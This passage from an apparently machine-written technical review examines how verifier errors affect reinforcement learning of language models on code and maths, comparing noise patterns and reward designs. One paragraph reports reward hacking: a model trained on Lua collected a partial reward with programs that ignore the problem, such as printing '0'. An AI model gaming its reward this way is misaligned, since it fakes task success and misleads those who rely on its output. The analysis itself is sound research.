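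Qwen2.5-7B may have needed very little information from the rewards. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.2 percent, before the model's reasoning grew so long that it left no room for an answer. They concluded that training mostly brings out abilities the model already has.

Memorization could also explain Qwen2.5's apparent tolerance for noisy rewards on MATH-500. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2 percent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable,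 and fully reversed rewards quickly damaged the model. They did not test partial noise, such as a 40 percent flip rate, but their results make MATH-500 a poor benchmark for measuring how much noise Qwen2.5 tolerates.

Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent of questions reversed, but it was already the weaker model without errors. For this reason, Lv and colleagues limit their claim to models with strong reasoning abilities. Llama was also unstable on MBPP, where its score fell from a best of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training even with clean rewards, so errors may not be the only cause of the collapse in mathematics.

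Wrong answer keys, which repeat the same error each time the model sees a question, also give mixed results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong ones. Qwen tolerated wrong answers for up to 70 percent of questions in mathematics and science, but its performance on graph problems fell at 50 percent. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used answers they had confirmed to be wrong. This check matters because some earlier experiments had counted correct answers as wrong and so overstated their noise. With 50 percent noise, models did clearly worse than with clean data, and on problems from the difficult AIME mathematics competition they showed signs of collapse after 400 steps. Five newer training algorithms did no better than GRPO.

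### A smaller replication with separate flips

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* tested separate flips on GSM8K with the model OLMo-2 1B. After 80 updates with correct verdicts, test set accuracy rose from 18.3 to 44.4 percent. Two runs with 10 percent of verdicts flipped achieved 91 and 106 percent of that gain. Two runs with 30 percent flipped achieved 61 and 83 percent of the gain from correct verdicts, measured on a separate validation set after 60 updates.

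A run with flipped verdicts can beat a clean one because chance differences between runs are large. The two runs with 10 percent of verdicts flipped ended 3.8 points apart, about 15 percent of the gain, and there was only one clean run to compare them with. The experiment can therefore detect the loss at 30 percent but not a modest loss at 10 percent.

The paper explains the result at 10 percent by arguing that GRPO's normalization exactly cancels the shrinkage of the expected reward. But GRPO normalizes the rewards each group actually receives, not the expected rewards, so the shrinkage doesn't cancel. If half the answers are correct, the received rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 with or without flips, so flips reduce the advantage gap between correct and incorrect answers from 2 to 1.6, the full 20 percent. The Adam optimizer can recover some of this loss because it divides each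 gradient by its typical recent size, but random variation in the gradient adds to that size and limits the recovery.

With a reward for format alone, OLMo-2 kept only 16 and 30 percent of the gain, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, rewarded for stock phrases, came close to its clean-reward score on MATH-500. The models and tasks differ in many ways, but the comparison again suggests that Qwen's apparent tolerance came partly from its training before reinforcement learning.

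### How real errors cluster within a group

If the pattern matters, the next step is to find out which pattern real verifiers produce. No one appears to have measured this for code. In mathematics, Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B to each of 24,998 questions and checked them with rule-based verifiers. The correlation between errors on answers to the same question was 0.53, with a 95 percent interval of 0.50 to 0.56. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight answers with this correlation carry as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent ones:

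8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Some of this correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between questions. If a verifier makes more mistakes on some questions than on others, its errors cluster by question even when they are independent within each one. Xin did not separate this effect from dependence within questions, or train a model on these verdicts.

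A low effective number of answers doesn't imply worse training. In Plesner and colleagues' whole-group pattern, the errors are perfectly correlated, so the same formula gives one effective answer per group, yet this pattern did less harm than independent errors. The harm depends on whether the errors change the ranking within the group.

Real test suites are unlikely to reverse the reward completely, because they would have to reject every correct program and accept every incorrect one. A test with a wrong expected output usually rejects the correct programs and most of the incorrect ones too. If the reward requires passing every test, the whole group then fails, so the model learns nothing from that problem but isn't pushed in the wrong direction. The exception is when some incorrect programs make the same mistake as the test, as with the extended tests for MBPP problem 806.

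### What a tolerance figure means

Saying that training "tolerates 20 percent noise" means that the loss was too small to detect in a particular experiment. For Qwen3 8B on MBPP, whole-group flips at that rate, redrawn on each visit and equally likely in both directions, lowered the score by about half a point after 260 steps, though a loss of nearly three points can't be ruled out. The same rate may do more harm with another model, a shorter run or harder problems. Gupta and Joshi cite another set of experiments in which independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs omitted clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised the score with noise by about 6 points.

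The figure also cannot be compared directly with the error rate of a fixed test suite. When each visit has a new 20 percent chance of a flipped ranking, an MBPP problem still gets mostly correct rankings over its 33 visits. If the rankings were instead reversed on the same 20 percent of problems every time, 75 of the 374 problems would push the policy in the wrong direction throughout training, and further visits would reinforce the errors.

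Tolerance for verifier errors in training also doesn't carry over to other uses of the same verifier. The GSM8K study had a verifier choose among 32 answers from the untrained model. A perfect verifier raised accuracy from 20.9 to 77.2 percent, but one with 10 percent of its verdicts flipped reached only 53.1 percent, losing 43 percent of the gain. Training combines verdicts on thousands of answers, while selection picks one answer per question, so a single false positive can lead to a wrong choice.

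## Does it matter how many tests there are and how their results are combined?

Most of the experiments so far set the reward's error rates directly. In practice, these rates depend on the errors in individual tests and on the rule that combines the results. Under an all-pass reward, each added test lets fewer wrong programs through, but its expected output may be wrong, in which case every correct program fails. A pass-rate reward limits the damage from one bad test, but it gives wrong programs credit for the tests they pass.

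### How errors in single tests add up

Suppose each test has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and a wrong program has a 70 percent chance of slipping past a sound test. A correct program passes K tests only if all of them are sound, which has a probability of 0.95^K. A wrong program must also slip past every one, so its probability is (0.95 × 0.7)^K, or 0.665^K. This ignores wrong programs that happen to give the output a wrong test expects. The average J under an all-pass reward is then:

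J = 0.95^K − 0.665^K = 0.95^K · (1 − 0.7^K)

| Tests | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Average J | J on problems with no wrong test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 86% | 29% | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 74% | 9% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 60% | 2% | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 36% | 0.03% | 0.36 | 0.999 |

J peaks at six tests, because by then the suite catches most wrong programs and further tests mainly add false negatives. If only 1 percent of tests are wrong, the peak moves to ten tests and J reaches 0.88. If 5 percent are wrong but each sound test catches half of the wrong programs instead of 30 percent, J peaks at 0.76 with four tests.

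Suites of one test and twenty tests have a similar average J but make different errors. With one test, two thirds of wrong programs pass. With twenty, 64 percent of problems have at least one wrong test, so every program fails on them, but the verdicts on the remaining problems are almost perfect. The larger suite therefore makes many problems useless for training but rarely rewards wrong code. If training problems are plentiful, it may work better than its average J suggests.

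### Where independence fails

The calculation assumes that errors in different tests are independent and that a wrong program's chance of passing one test doesn't depend on whether it passed another. Neither assumption holds for most real test suites.

Wrong expected outputs often share a cause. For example, the faulty reference solution for MBPP problem 806 produced 48 of them. If the same 5 percent of wrong tests all belonged to 5 percent of the problems, the other 95 percent of problems would have no wrong tests, however many tests they had. Average J would then keep rising towards 0.95 as tests were added.

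But wrong programs are harder to catch than the calculation assumes, because similar tests tend to miss the same bugs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, measured this on 1,840 competition problems with an average of about 37 known wrong submissions each. As they added randomly generated inputs, the share of wrong programs caught leveled off below 100 percent. They approximate this with the survey-sampling formula from the previous section, which converts correlated tests into a smaller number of independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of tests is equivalent to only five independent ones, which would catch 83 percent of wrong programs in the example above. The best average J falls from 0.65 to about 0.49.

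That formula is only a rough guide. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which a developer decides which trained models to release. He finds that no single "effective number" of tests generally gives the right acceptance rates for both good and bad candidates. Under Pollanen's assumptions, adding tests always catches more bad candidates, but correlation between the tests can make the improvement extremely slow. One target that requires 8 independent tests requires 5,182 tests at a correlation of 0.5.

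Tests written by a language model may be especially likely to miss the same bugs. Ma and colleagues asked models to write 50 complete tests per problem. Many of the tests were invalid, and the suites often caught less than 60 percent of wrong programs. Solutions written by language models passed these tests much more easily than they passed official ones. A large suite can therefore look strict but still accept the bugs the policy is most likely to write.

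Redundant tests can make an all-pass reward less accurate. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) represents a test suite as a table showing which known wrong programs fail which tests, and argues that the table's rank (its number of independent rows or columns) limits how many tests are needed to tell the known errors apart. Any test beyond that number adds no information about those errors, but if its expected output is wrong, an all-pass reward will reject correct programs.

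### Accepting programs that pass most tests

One way to tolerate a few wrong tests is to accept any program that passes most of the suite. In the example with twenty tests, requiring 17 passes instead of 20 raises average J from 0.36 to 0.93. This works because the suite rarely has more than three wrong tests, and few wrong programs pass 17 tests if their failures are independent.

Pollanen's results show how much the benefit of combining tests depends on their errors being independent. In the model, a good candidate fails each test 5 percent of the time and a bad one passes 30 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, requiring 15 of 20 passes accepts nearly all the good candidates and about 4 in 100,000 bad ones. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the same rule accepts 4.5 percent of bad candidates. With a hundred bad candidates for every good one, only 18 percent of those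 accepted are then good. When a policy almost never solves a training problem, bad programs similarly outnumber good ones, so most of the programs that a lenient rule rewards could be wrong.

A program that mishandles a single edge case may fail only one or two of twenty tests, and it fails the same ones every time. A rule that accepts any program passing at least 17 of the 20 tests will always accept it, making the program a persistent false positive even though the tests caught its bug.

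### One wrong test under two rewards

A pass-rate reward has no threshold, so a correct program can still score higher than one with a small bug even when a test is wrong. Suppose a suite has ten tests, one of them wrong, and the policy writes eight programs. Two are correct and pass nine tests. The other six fail the wrong test and at least one sound test, so they pass at most eight.

| Programs | Tests passed | Advantage, all-pass | Advantage, pass-rate |
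|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 9 of 10 | 0 | +1.03 each |
| Two nearly correct | 8 of 10 | 0 | +0.71 each |
| Two half correct | 5 of 10 | 0 | −0.24 each |
| One mostly wrong | 2 of 10 | 0 | −1.19 |
| One entirely wrong | 0 of 10 | 0 | −1.82 |

Under the all-pass reward, the policy learns nothing from this group. Under the pass-rate reward, it mostly learns the right behavior, but the two nearly correct programs get about two thirds as much reinforcement as the correct ones. If the group contained no correct programs, the nearly correct ones would get the highest advantages.

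Now suppose one of the nearly correct programs makes the same mistake as the wrong test and passes all ten tests. Under the all-pass reward, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and every other program, including the correct ones, gets −0.38. Under the pass-rate reward, it still has the highest advantage, +1.18, but the correct programs get +0.88, so training reinforces them too.

A wrong program outscores a correct one under a pass-rate reward only if the wrong tests it passes outnumber the sound tests it fails. A single wrong expected output rarely allows this, but a buggy reference solution can. On the extended tests for MBPP problem 806, a correct program passes 54 of 102 tests and a program that copies the reference's bug passes all 102, so the buggy program also scores higher under a pass-rate reward.

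As the policy improves, GRPO's normalization can remove the benefit of using a pass-rate reward instead of an all-pass reward. If seven correct programs each score 0.9 and one wrong program scores 1, GRPO gives the wrong program an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one −0.38, the same values as under the all-pass reward.

Plesner and colleagues used a pass-rate reward, the more favorable case, and flipping single tests for the whole group did little harm. Under an all-pass reward, flipping each of the three tests with 10 percent probability would have made correct programs fail in 27 percent of groups. They didn't train with that reward, so their experiment doesn't show how much accuracy the pass-rate reward preserved.

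### Do pass-rate rewards train better models?

Pass-rate rewards are also popular for a reason unrelated to wrong tests. On hard problems, sometimes no program in the group passes every test, so an all-pass reward gives no signal, while a pass-rate reward still can. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this extra signal leads to a better model. They trained three models with GRPO, and one of them also with RLOO, a related method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They trained for 768 steps, with 16 programs per problem, on 3,521 problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems.

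The table gives the percentage of 403 test problems solved, with the all-pass result first.

| Model and method | First attempt, all-pass / pass-rate | Within 16 attempts, all-pass / pass-rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 / 40.9 | 57.6 / 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 / 40.8 | 58.8 / 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 / 44.2 | 59.1 / 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 / 22.8 | 30.5 / 28.8 |

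In the first setting, the pass-rate reward gave higher scores early in training, but the lead disappeared. Final first-attempt scores were about equal, except that Qwen3-4B did better with the all-pass reward. With 16 attempts, the all-pass reward was ahead by about two points in every row. The scores have no confidence intervals, so the small differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a lasting benefit from partial credit.

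Li and colleagues then looked at 392 problems for which no program in the group passed every test. They took one small training step on each group and measured the change in the model's probability of writing a known correct solution. On average, that probability barely changed. One reason is that the pass rate is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. In one problem, each cell of a grid must be replaced by the product of all the other cells. A brute-force program that multiplied everything and divided passed 84 percent of the tests before it ran out of time, while a program closer to the proper method failed every test because of one logical error.

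A language model compared the failed programs with a correct solution, to estimate how common this is. On 57.4 percent of the problems, training reinforced at least one program with an unsuitable approach and penalized at least one that needed only a small fix. With other prompts and a second judge, the figure ranged from 21.5 to 41.9 percent, so the effect seems real but its frequency is uncertain.

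Easy tests add to the problem because a program can earn most of the reward without handling the difficult cases. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary* that for 53 percent of problems in the TACO dataset, Qwen3-8B already passed more than 90 percent of the tests over 80 percent of the time. When they trained the model to revise its code over several turns, it scored 29.4 percent on Codeforces competition problems with a plain pass-rate reward, compared with 31.6 percent with an all-pass reward.

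Their remedy, which gives more weight to rarely passed tests and adds an all-pass reward, reached 40.4 percent. But programs also rarely pass wrong tests. A wrong test that every program fails does no harm because it adds nothing to any reward, but one that a few wrong programs pass could give those programs a large bonus. Their experiments did not cover this case. Li and colleagues tried a simpler weighting by difficulty and found no clear gain.

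Partial credit can also reward code that makes no attempt at the problem. *Agnostics* (2025) describes training Qwen3 4B to write programs in Lua, with a reward of 0.2 for code that ran without errors but gave a wrong answer. The model learned to collect this reward with programs that ignored the problem, such as ones that just printed "0". A pass-rate reward is harder to exploit, but a program that always prints "0" still earns credit for every test whose answer is 0.

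*Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a report on an 8-billion-parameter model, favors pass-rate rewards. After 100 training steps, the model scored 61.0 on LiveCodeBench with a pass-rate reward and 59.2 with an all-pass one. This could be the same early lead that Li and colleagues saw fade. The developers also found tests in open datasets that fail correct code, which would give the pass-rate reward a further advantage. Li and colleagues, by contrast, used LeetCode tests that had been checked against reference solutions and added no errors to them, so their results don't show which reward works better when tests are wrong.

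### A reward designed for wrong synthetic tests

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called RobustTests. Its reward is 1.1 for a program that passes every test, −0.1 for one that passes none, and a tenth of the pass rate for any other.

If no program in a group passes every test, this design works much like a pass-rate reward. The partial rewards are small, but GRPO's normalization enlarges the differences between them. In the group of eight above, the correct programs get +0.76 and the nearly correct ones +0.59. If one program passes every test, its reward is so much larger that the result resembles an all-pass reward. This is useful if that program is correct. But if it has the same error as the wrong test, the correct programs get −0.23, compared with +0.88 under a plain pass-rate reward.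 The design therefore protects against wrong tests that no program passes, but gives little protection against wrong tests that some incorrect programs pass.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 competition problems with roughly 40 tests each, using three sets of tests. The table shows how much the score changed when the stepwise reward replaced an all-pass reward.

| Tests used in training | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
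|---|---|---|
| Original CodeContests+ tests | +0.89 | +2.18 |
| RobustTests | +0.55 | +0.03 |
| RobustTests without the input validator | +1.19 | +2.24 |

The validator, a program that rejects inputs that break the problem's rules, removed about 30 percent of the generated tests. The stepwise reward helped most without the validator, as expected if partial credit protects against wrong tests. But the gains are small and have no confidence intervals, and the three test sets also differ in how well they catch wrong programs.

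Manual inspection showed that about 10 percent of the tests the validator accepted were still invalid. For example, one problem asks for the lengths of a tree's edges and guarantees that each is at least 1, but the expected output of a synthetic test included some lengths of 0, so the test rejected correct answers from Qwen3-32B.

The model scored 67.8 on LiveCodeBench when trained with these tests and an all-pass reward, more than the 65.4 it reached with the original tests. If a tenth of tests were wrong independently and each rejected every correct program, only 1.5 percent of problems with 40 tests would have no wrong tests, and the model should have learned almost nothing. This calculation greatly overstates the damage here, so the invalid tests must be concentrated in fewer problems, or correct programs must often pass them anyway.

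### Which reward suits which errors

If the expected outputs are reliable, the evidence favors an all-pass reward, at least for long training runs. It doesn't reward a wrong program for passing easy tests, and in Li and colleagues' comparisons its final results were equal or better. Its main weakness is the lack of signal on hard problems. In the same comparisons, using a pass-rate reward for the first 256 steps before switching to all-pass made little difference to the final scores.

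Partial credit is clearly better in theory when a suite has a few isolated wrong tests, because correct programs can still rank first. The same principle applies when choosing among finished programs by how many tests each passes. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) found that such choices kept improving as a language model wrote more tests, although this depends on the tests being right often enough. The evidence for training is much weaker and consists mainly of the small gains from the stepwise reward. None of these experiments compared the two rewards while varying only the share of wrong tests.

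When many wrong tests come from the same faulty reference solution, neither reward corrects for them, so it may be better to remove the affected problems. *Klear-Reasoner* kept only problems that DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, could solve often enough in 16 attempts, and training on these gave better results than training on the full set. This filter removes problems whose tests reject all correct code, but it also removes some that are simply too hard, so the improvement may not come only from better tests. It would also keep a problem like MBPP 806 if the stronger model's code often had the same error as the reference solution.

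## Is accepting wrong code worse than rejecting right code?

Two verifiers can have the same J even if one errs only by accepting wrong programs and the other only by rejecting correct ones. Experiments have given conflicting results about which error does more harm. One possible explanation, based on the equation for GRPO, is that random false positives slow learning more on problems the policy usually fails, while random false negatives slow it more on problems the policy usually solves. When errors recur, as they do in fixed test suites, false positives can also teach the policy a bug.

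### The argument against false positives

A false positive rewards a wrong program, so the policy produces it more often. On a problem that the policy rarely solves, a false negative often only removes the learning signal from a group of samples.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies verifiers whose rejections are mostly right but whose acceptances are often wrong. On code problems, public tests caught 82 to 91 percent of the wrong programs, so their false positive rate (FPR) was 9 to 18 percent. If such tests never rejected correct code, 45 to 62 percent of the accepted programs would still be wrong on a problem that the policy solves 10 percent of the time, compared with only 1 to 2 percent on a problem that it solves 90 percent of the time.

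The argument therefore applies best to a weak policy. Once most programs in a group are correct, a false negative also penalizes correct code.

The case against false positives is stronger when errors recur, because the policy can learn to produce a bug that always passes. With a recurring false negative, the tests reject one correct approach but usually accept another, which the policy can learn instead.

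### Weak tests and faulty tests in AceReason-Nemotron

*AceReason-Nemotron* studied both kinds of error with real test suites. It used GRPO, with an all-pass reward and no KL penalty, to train two models of 7 and 14 billion parameters that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The final training set contained 8,520 competition problems, selected to keep both kinds of error low. For example, problems with several valid outputs were removed, because comparison with a single expected output would reject correct programs, and the tests were chosen to cover difficult edge cases.

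They then ran two ablations, experiments that change one part of a training recipe to measure its effect. In each, they mixed flawed problems into the training data.

To create false positives, the developers added problems with weak tests. Some came from the unfiltered training data of DeepCoder, another open project, whose tests accept some programs that fail the official tests. Partway through training, accuracy on the evaluation problems suddenly dropped. The developers suspect the model had learned to ignore edge cases or write brute-force solutions that were too slow, and that the stronger evaluation tests rejected these programs.

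To create false negatives, the developers added problems whose tests they couldn't verify or whose official solution failed the supplied tests. This time accuracy didn't drop, but it stopped improving early, below the best the model could reach. They suggest that the model discarded correct algorithms on the flawed problems and then couldn't solve evaluation problems that needed them.

False negatives alone are not enough for that explanation. Under an all-pass reward, a test that every program in a group fails produces no update, so the model would discard a correct algorithm only if the tests accepted another program in the same group. That program could be a correct one that happened to satisfy an overly strict test, or a wrong one that matched a faulty expected output, in which case the group also contains a false positive. If most of the faulty tests failed every program, the early plateau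 may instead reflect training time spent on problems that produced no updates.

The two results fit the idea that false positives make a model worse, while false negatives keep it from improving. But they don't compare equal amounts of error. The developers report no error rates for the added problems, and in their discussion they don't specify which of the two models they used. The added problems may also have differed from the originals in difficulty or subject, not only in test quality.

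### Equal J with opposite errors

*Rate or Fate?* provides the cleanest comparison on code, because Rad and colleagues set the error rates themselves. Qwen2.5-3B started at about 12.8 percent accuracy and was trained with two verifiers that each had a J of 0.3. It reached 16.0 percent with the verifier that made only false negatives (an FNR of 70 percent) and 14.6 percent with the one that made only false positives (an FPR of 70 percent). With perfect verdicts, it reached 20.8 percent.

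These verifiers affect training in very different ways. Consider a problem that the policy solves 12.8 percent of the time, with groups of eight:

- **False negatives only:** 73 percent of groups contain no accepted program and produce no update. In the other groups, every accepted program is correct.
- **False positives only:** 91 percent of groups contain both accepted and rejected programs and produce an update. But 83 percent of the accepted programs are wrong.

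In this experiment, fewer but cleaner updates worked better. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are "especially dangerous", which is a strong conclusion to draw from one pair of settings. The difference is only about eight of the 594 validation problems, and the published averages have no uncertainty intervals.

They also cite their late-time formulas in support, but those formulas imply the opposite. As described earlier, the failure rate eventually falls as 1/t² without false negatives and only as 1/t with them, so a verifier that makes only false positives should lead to a lower failure rate in the long run. Training was far from that stage, with about 15 percent of problems solved.

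### Evidence that false negatives do more harm

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, flipping verdicts at random to produce FPRs and FNRs from 0 to 50 percent in steps of 10 points. They trained each model only once with each combination of FPR, FNR and number of rollouts per problem (8, 16 or 32), for 108 runs per model. Each run made one pass over the data.

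For each model, they fitted a quadratic equation that predicts accuracy from the two error rates and the number of rollouts. The table shows the predicted change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a perfect verifier to one that makes only one kind of error. "Final" is the accuracy at the last step and "best" is the highest during training.

| Model and score | FPR 30% | FNR 30% | FPR 50% | FNR 50% |
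|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, final | −6.1 | −2.1 | −14.1 | −9.7 |
| 0.5B, best | −1.2 | +0.7 | −5.8 | −4.8 |
| 1.5B, final | +8.5 | +7.8 | +4.9 | +2.6 |
| 1.5B, best | +7.5 | +7.4 | +5.8 | +3.6 |

Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that false negatives steadily harm training, while a moderate rate of false positives helps. The table only weakly supports this. False negatives reduce the larger model's final accuracy more than false positives do, but the difference is less than one point at a 30 percent error rate and about two points at 50 percent. For the smaller model, false positives reduce accuracy by about four points more than false negatives at both rates.

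The predicted benefit from errors is also doubtful. For the larger model, the equation gives almost the same bonus for false negatives as for false positives. Its main terms come close to

0.57 · (FPR + FNR) − (FPR + FNR)²

Since FPR + FNR equals 1 − J, the fit depends almost entirely on J rather than on the kind of error. The rise at moderate error rates may be an artifact of fitting a quadratic curve, which has to bulge in the middle if true accuracy stays level and then falls steeply as J approaches zero. Mitsuhashi and colleagues advise caution about the predicted optimum, an FPR of 30 percent with no false negatives.

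They also asked whether more computation can make up for wrong verdicts. In the fitted equations, going from 8 to 32 rollouts per problem adds 6.9 points for the larger model and 12.4 for the smaller one. Error rates of 40 percent in both directions lower the larger model's score by about 18 points, so four times as many rollouts recover well under half of the loss. In further runs with equal error rates, they used between 4 and 64 rollouts. The larger model did better with 64 rollouts and 30 percent errors than with 4 rollouts and perfect verdicts, and the smaller one did so even with 40 percent errors. Extra rollouts can therefore compensate for many errors when the alternative is a small clean run, but they had diminishing returns and didn't generally close the gap between noisy and clean training.

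This doesn't refute the theory that random errors change only the speed of learning. That theory is about the number of updates, whereas more rollouts mainly make each update more precise. The experiment also used a small KL penalty, and the theory predicts that errors lower the final accuracy when there is such a penalty.

Naturally occurring errors give further reason to worry about false negatives. *TinyV* (2025) examined a rule-based verifier for mathematics that often rejects correct answers written in an unfamiliar form. Early in training, the verifier marked every rollout wrong for 50 percent of questions, while a language model checking the same answers did so for 35 percent. The share of questions with a success to learn from was thus 50 percent instead of 65, a loss of almost a quarter. By the end of training, 46.7 percent of the questions given to Qwen2.5-7B had produced at least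 one false negative.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) compared training on the original tasks of SWE-Gym, a collection of repairs to real software projects, with training on a cleaned set. The original set included tasks whose tests reject correct patches. Averaged over two benchmarks, the three runs on clean tasks gained 5.1, 2.8 and 4.0 points over the starting model, and the three runs on the original tasks gained 0.4, 2.3 and 1.5. The tests for the clean tasks still accepted many wrong patches. In a sample of 300 patches that passed during two of the clean runs, 87 were wrong, 97 were correct and 116 couldn't be classified with confidence. The agents improved anyway, so a large share of false positives doesn't always ruin training. But the comparison doesn't show that false negatives are worse, since no run removed the false positives and kept the false negatives.

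### How the answer depends on the policy's success rate

The advantage gap derived earlier, J / √(q(1 − q)), may explain part of the disagreement. This gap is how much more advantage a correct program gets than an incorrect one, and q is the share of all programs that the verifier accepts. Two verifiers with the same J can have different gaps if they accept different shares of programs.

Take two verifiers with a J of 0.8, one with an FPR of 20 percent and no false negatives, the other with an FNR of 20 percent and no false positives. If the policy solves a problem 10 percent of the time, the first accepts all of the correct programs and a fifth of the wrong ones:

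q = 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.28, so the gap is 0.8 / √(0.28 × 0.72) = 1.78

The second accepts four fifths of the correct programs and nothing else:

q = 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, so the gap is 0.8 / √(0.08 × 0.92) = 2.95

At a success rate of 90 percent, the two values of q become 0.92 and 0.72, and the gaps trade places.

| Success rate | Gap, perfect verdicts | Gap, FPR 20% | Gap, FNR 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
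| 10% | 3.33 | 1.78 | 2.95 |
| 30% | 2.18 | 1.61 | 1.87 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 70% | 2.18 | 1.87 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.95 | 1.78 |

When most programs are wrong, false positives greatly increase the number of accepted programs, so each accepted program receives less advantage. When most programs are correct, false negatives greatly increase the number of rejected programs, so a rejected program, which is often correct, receives a smaller penalty. Which error is worse changes at a success rate of 50 percent, regardless of group size, but the difference between them is smaller in smaller groups. In groups of eight at a success rate of 10 percent, the advantage gap is 1.59 with false positives and 1.91 with false negatives.

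According to the equation for large groups, raising a problem's success rate from 10 to 50 percent takes 1.49 times as many updates with false positives as with perfect verdicts, and 1.16 times as many with false negatives. Because the two errors have symmetric effects, these factors swap between 50 and 90 percent. Going from 10 to 90 percent therefore takes the same number of updates with either error, 1.32 times as many as with perfect verdicts. False negatives are clearly worse if training continues to 99 percent, where the total is 2.5 times that with perfect verdicts, compared with 1.2 times for false positives. Which error appears worse could therefore depend on whether an experiment stops early or runs until the policy is nearly perfect.

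The policy in *Rate or Fate?* started with a success rate of 12.8 percent. At that rate, the equation predicts that false positives do more harm than false negatives, and they did. With a J of 0.3 and large groups, the predicted gap is 2.3 times as large for a verifier with only false negatives as for one with only false positives. In groups of eight, it is 1.25 times as large. The measured gain was 1.8 times as large with only false negatives.

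The direction of the GSM8K results also fits the crossover. Final accuracy after clean training with 16 rollouts, estimated from the fitted equations, was about 46 percent for the smaller model and 65 percent for the larger one. False positives lowered accuracy more than false negatives did for the smaller model, which ended below the crossover, while false negatives did slightly more harm to the larger model, which ended above it. Each setting was run only once and the differences are a few points, so the results are consistent with the crossover but do not confirm it.

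An average success rate is also a crude guide, because the equation applies to each problem separately. A policy with 50 percent accuracy might solve every problem half the time, or always solve half of them and never solve the rest. The equation predicts almost no learning on problems that a policy always or never solves, so in the second case neither kind of random error would affect its learning much.

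### An experiment that can't separate the two errors

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, 20 of which had unequal rates. The experiment can't settle which error is worse, because the way they introduced the errors makes false positives and false negatives interchangeable.

For each group of 16 programs, the software made two independent random decisions. With a probability equal to the FNR, it changed every passed test in the group to a fail. With a probability equal to the FPR, it changed every failed test to a pass. There are three possible results:

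- **Neither change**, with probability (1 − FNR)(1 − FPR): the advantages are correct.
- **Both changes**, with probability FNR × FPR: every result is inverted, so every advantage changes sign.
- **Exactly one change**, with the remaining probability: all the tests fail or all of them pass, so every program gets the same reward and every advantage is zero.

Swapping the FPR and the FNR leaves all three probabilities the same. GRPO receives only the advantages, so it can't distinguish a verifier with an FPR of 40 percent and an FNR of 5 percent from one with the rates reversed. The fixed penalty for responses without code doesn't make them distinguishable. When exactly one change occurs in a group where some responses lack code, the advantages favor the responses with code in the same way whether all the tests passed or all failed.

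Scores still differ between settings that swap the two error rates. The best validation score was 0.860 with an FPR of 15 percent and an FNR of 50 percent, and 0.886 with the rates reversed. With an FPR of 30 percent and an FNR of 50 percent, it was 0.888, compared with 0.864 when reversed. Of the ten such pairs, the setting with more false negatives scored higher in six, the setting with more false positives scored higher in three, and one was a tie. Since swapping the rates has no true effect, these differences of up to 2.6 points come from chance and indicate how much two single runs can vary.

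An earlier version of the paper advised developers to increase a verifier's precision, the share of its acceptances that are correct, even if it meant rejecting more correct programs. This advice was based on the experiment with language-model judges, where the smaller judge approved more failing code and produced a much worse policy. The current version withdraws the general conclusion, partly because precision depends on the policy as well as the judge. A judge with an FPR of 20 percent and an FNR of 5 percent has a precision of 98 percent if 90 percent of the results it judges are passes, but only 83 percent if half are. The poor policy may therefore have partly caused the smaller judge's low precision, as well as resulting from it.

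### What decides the direction

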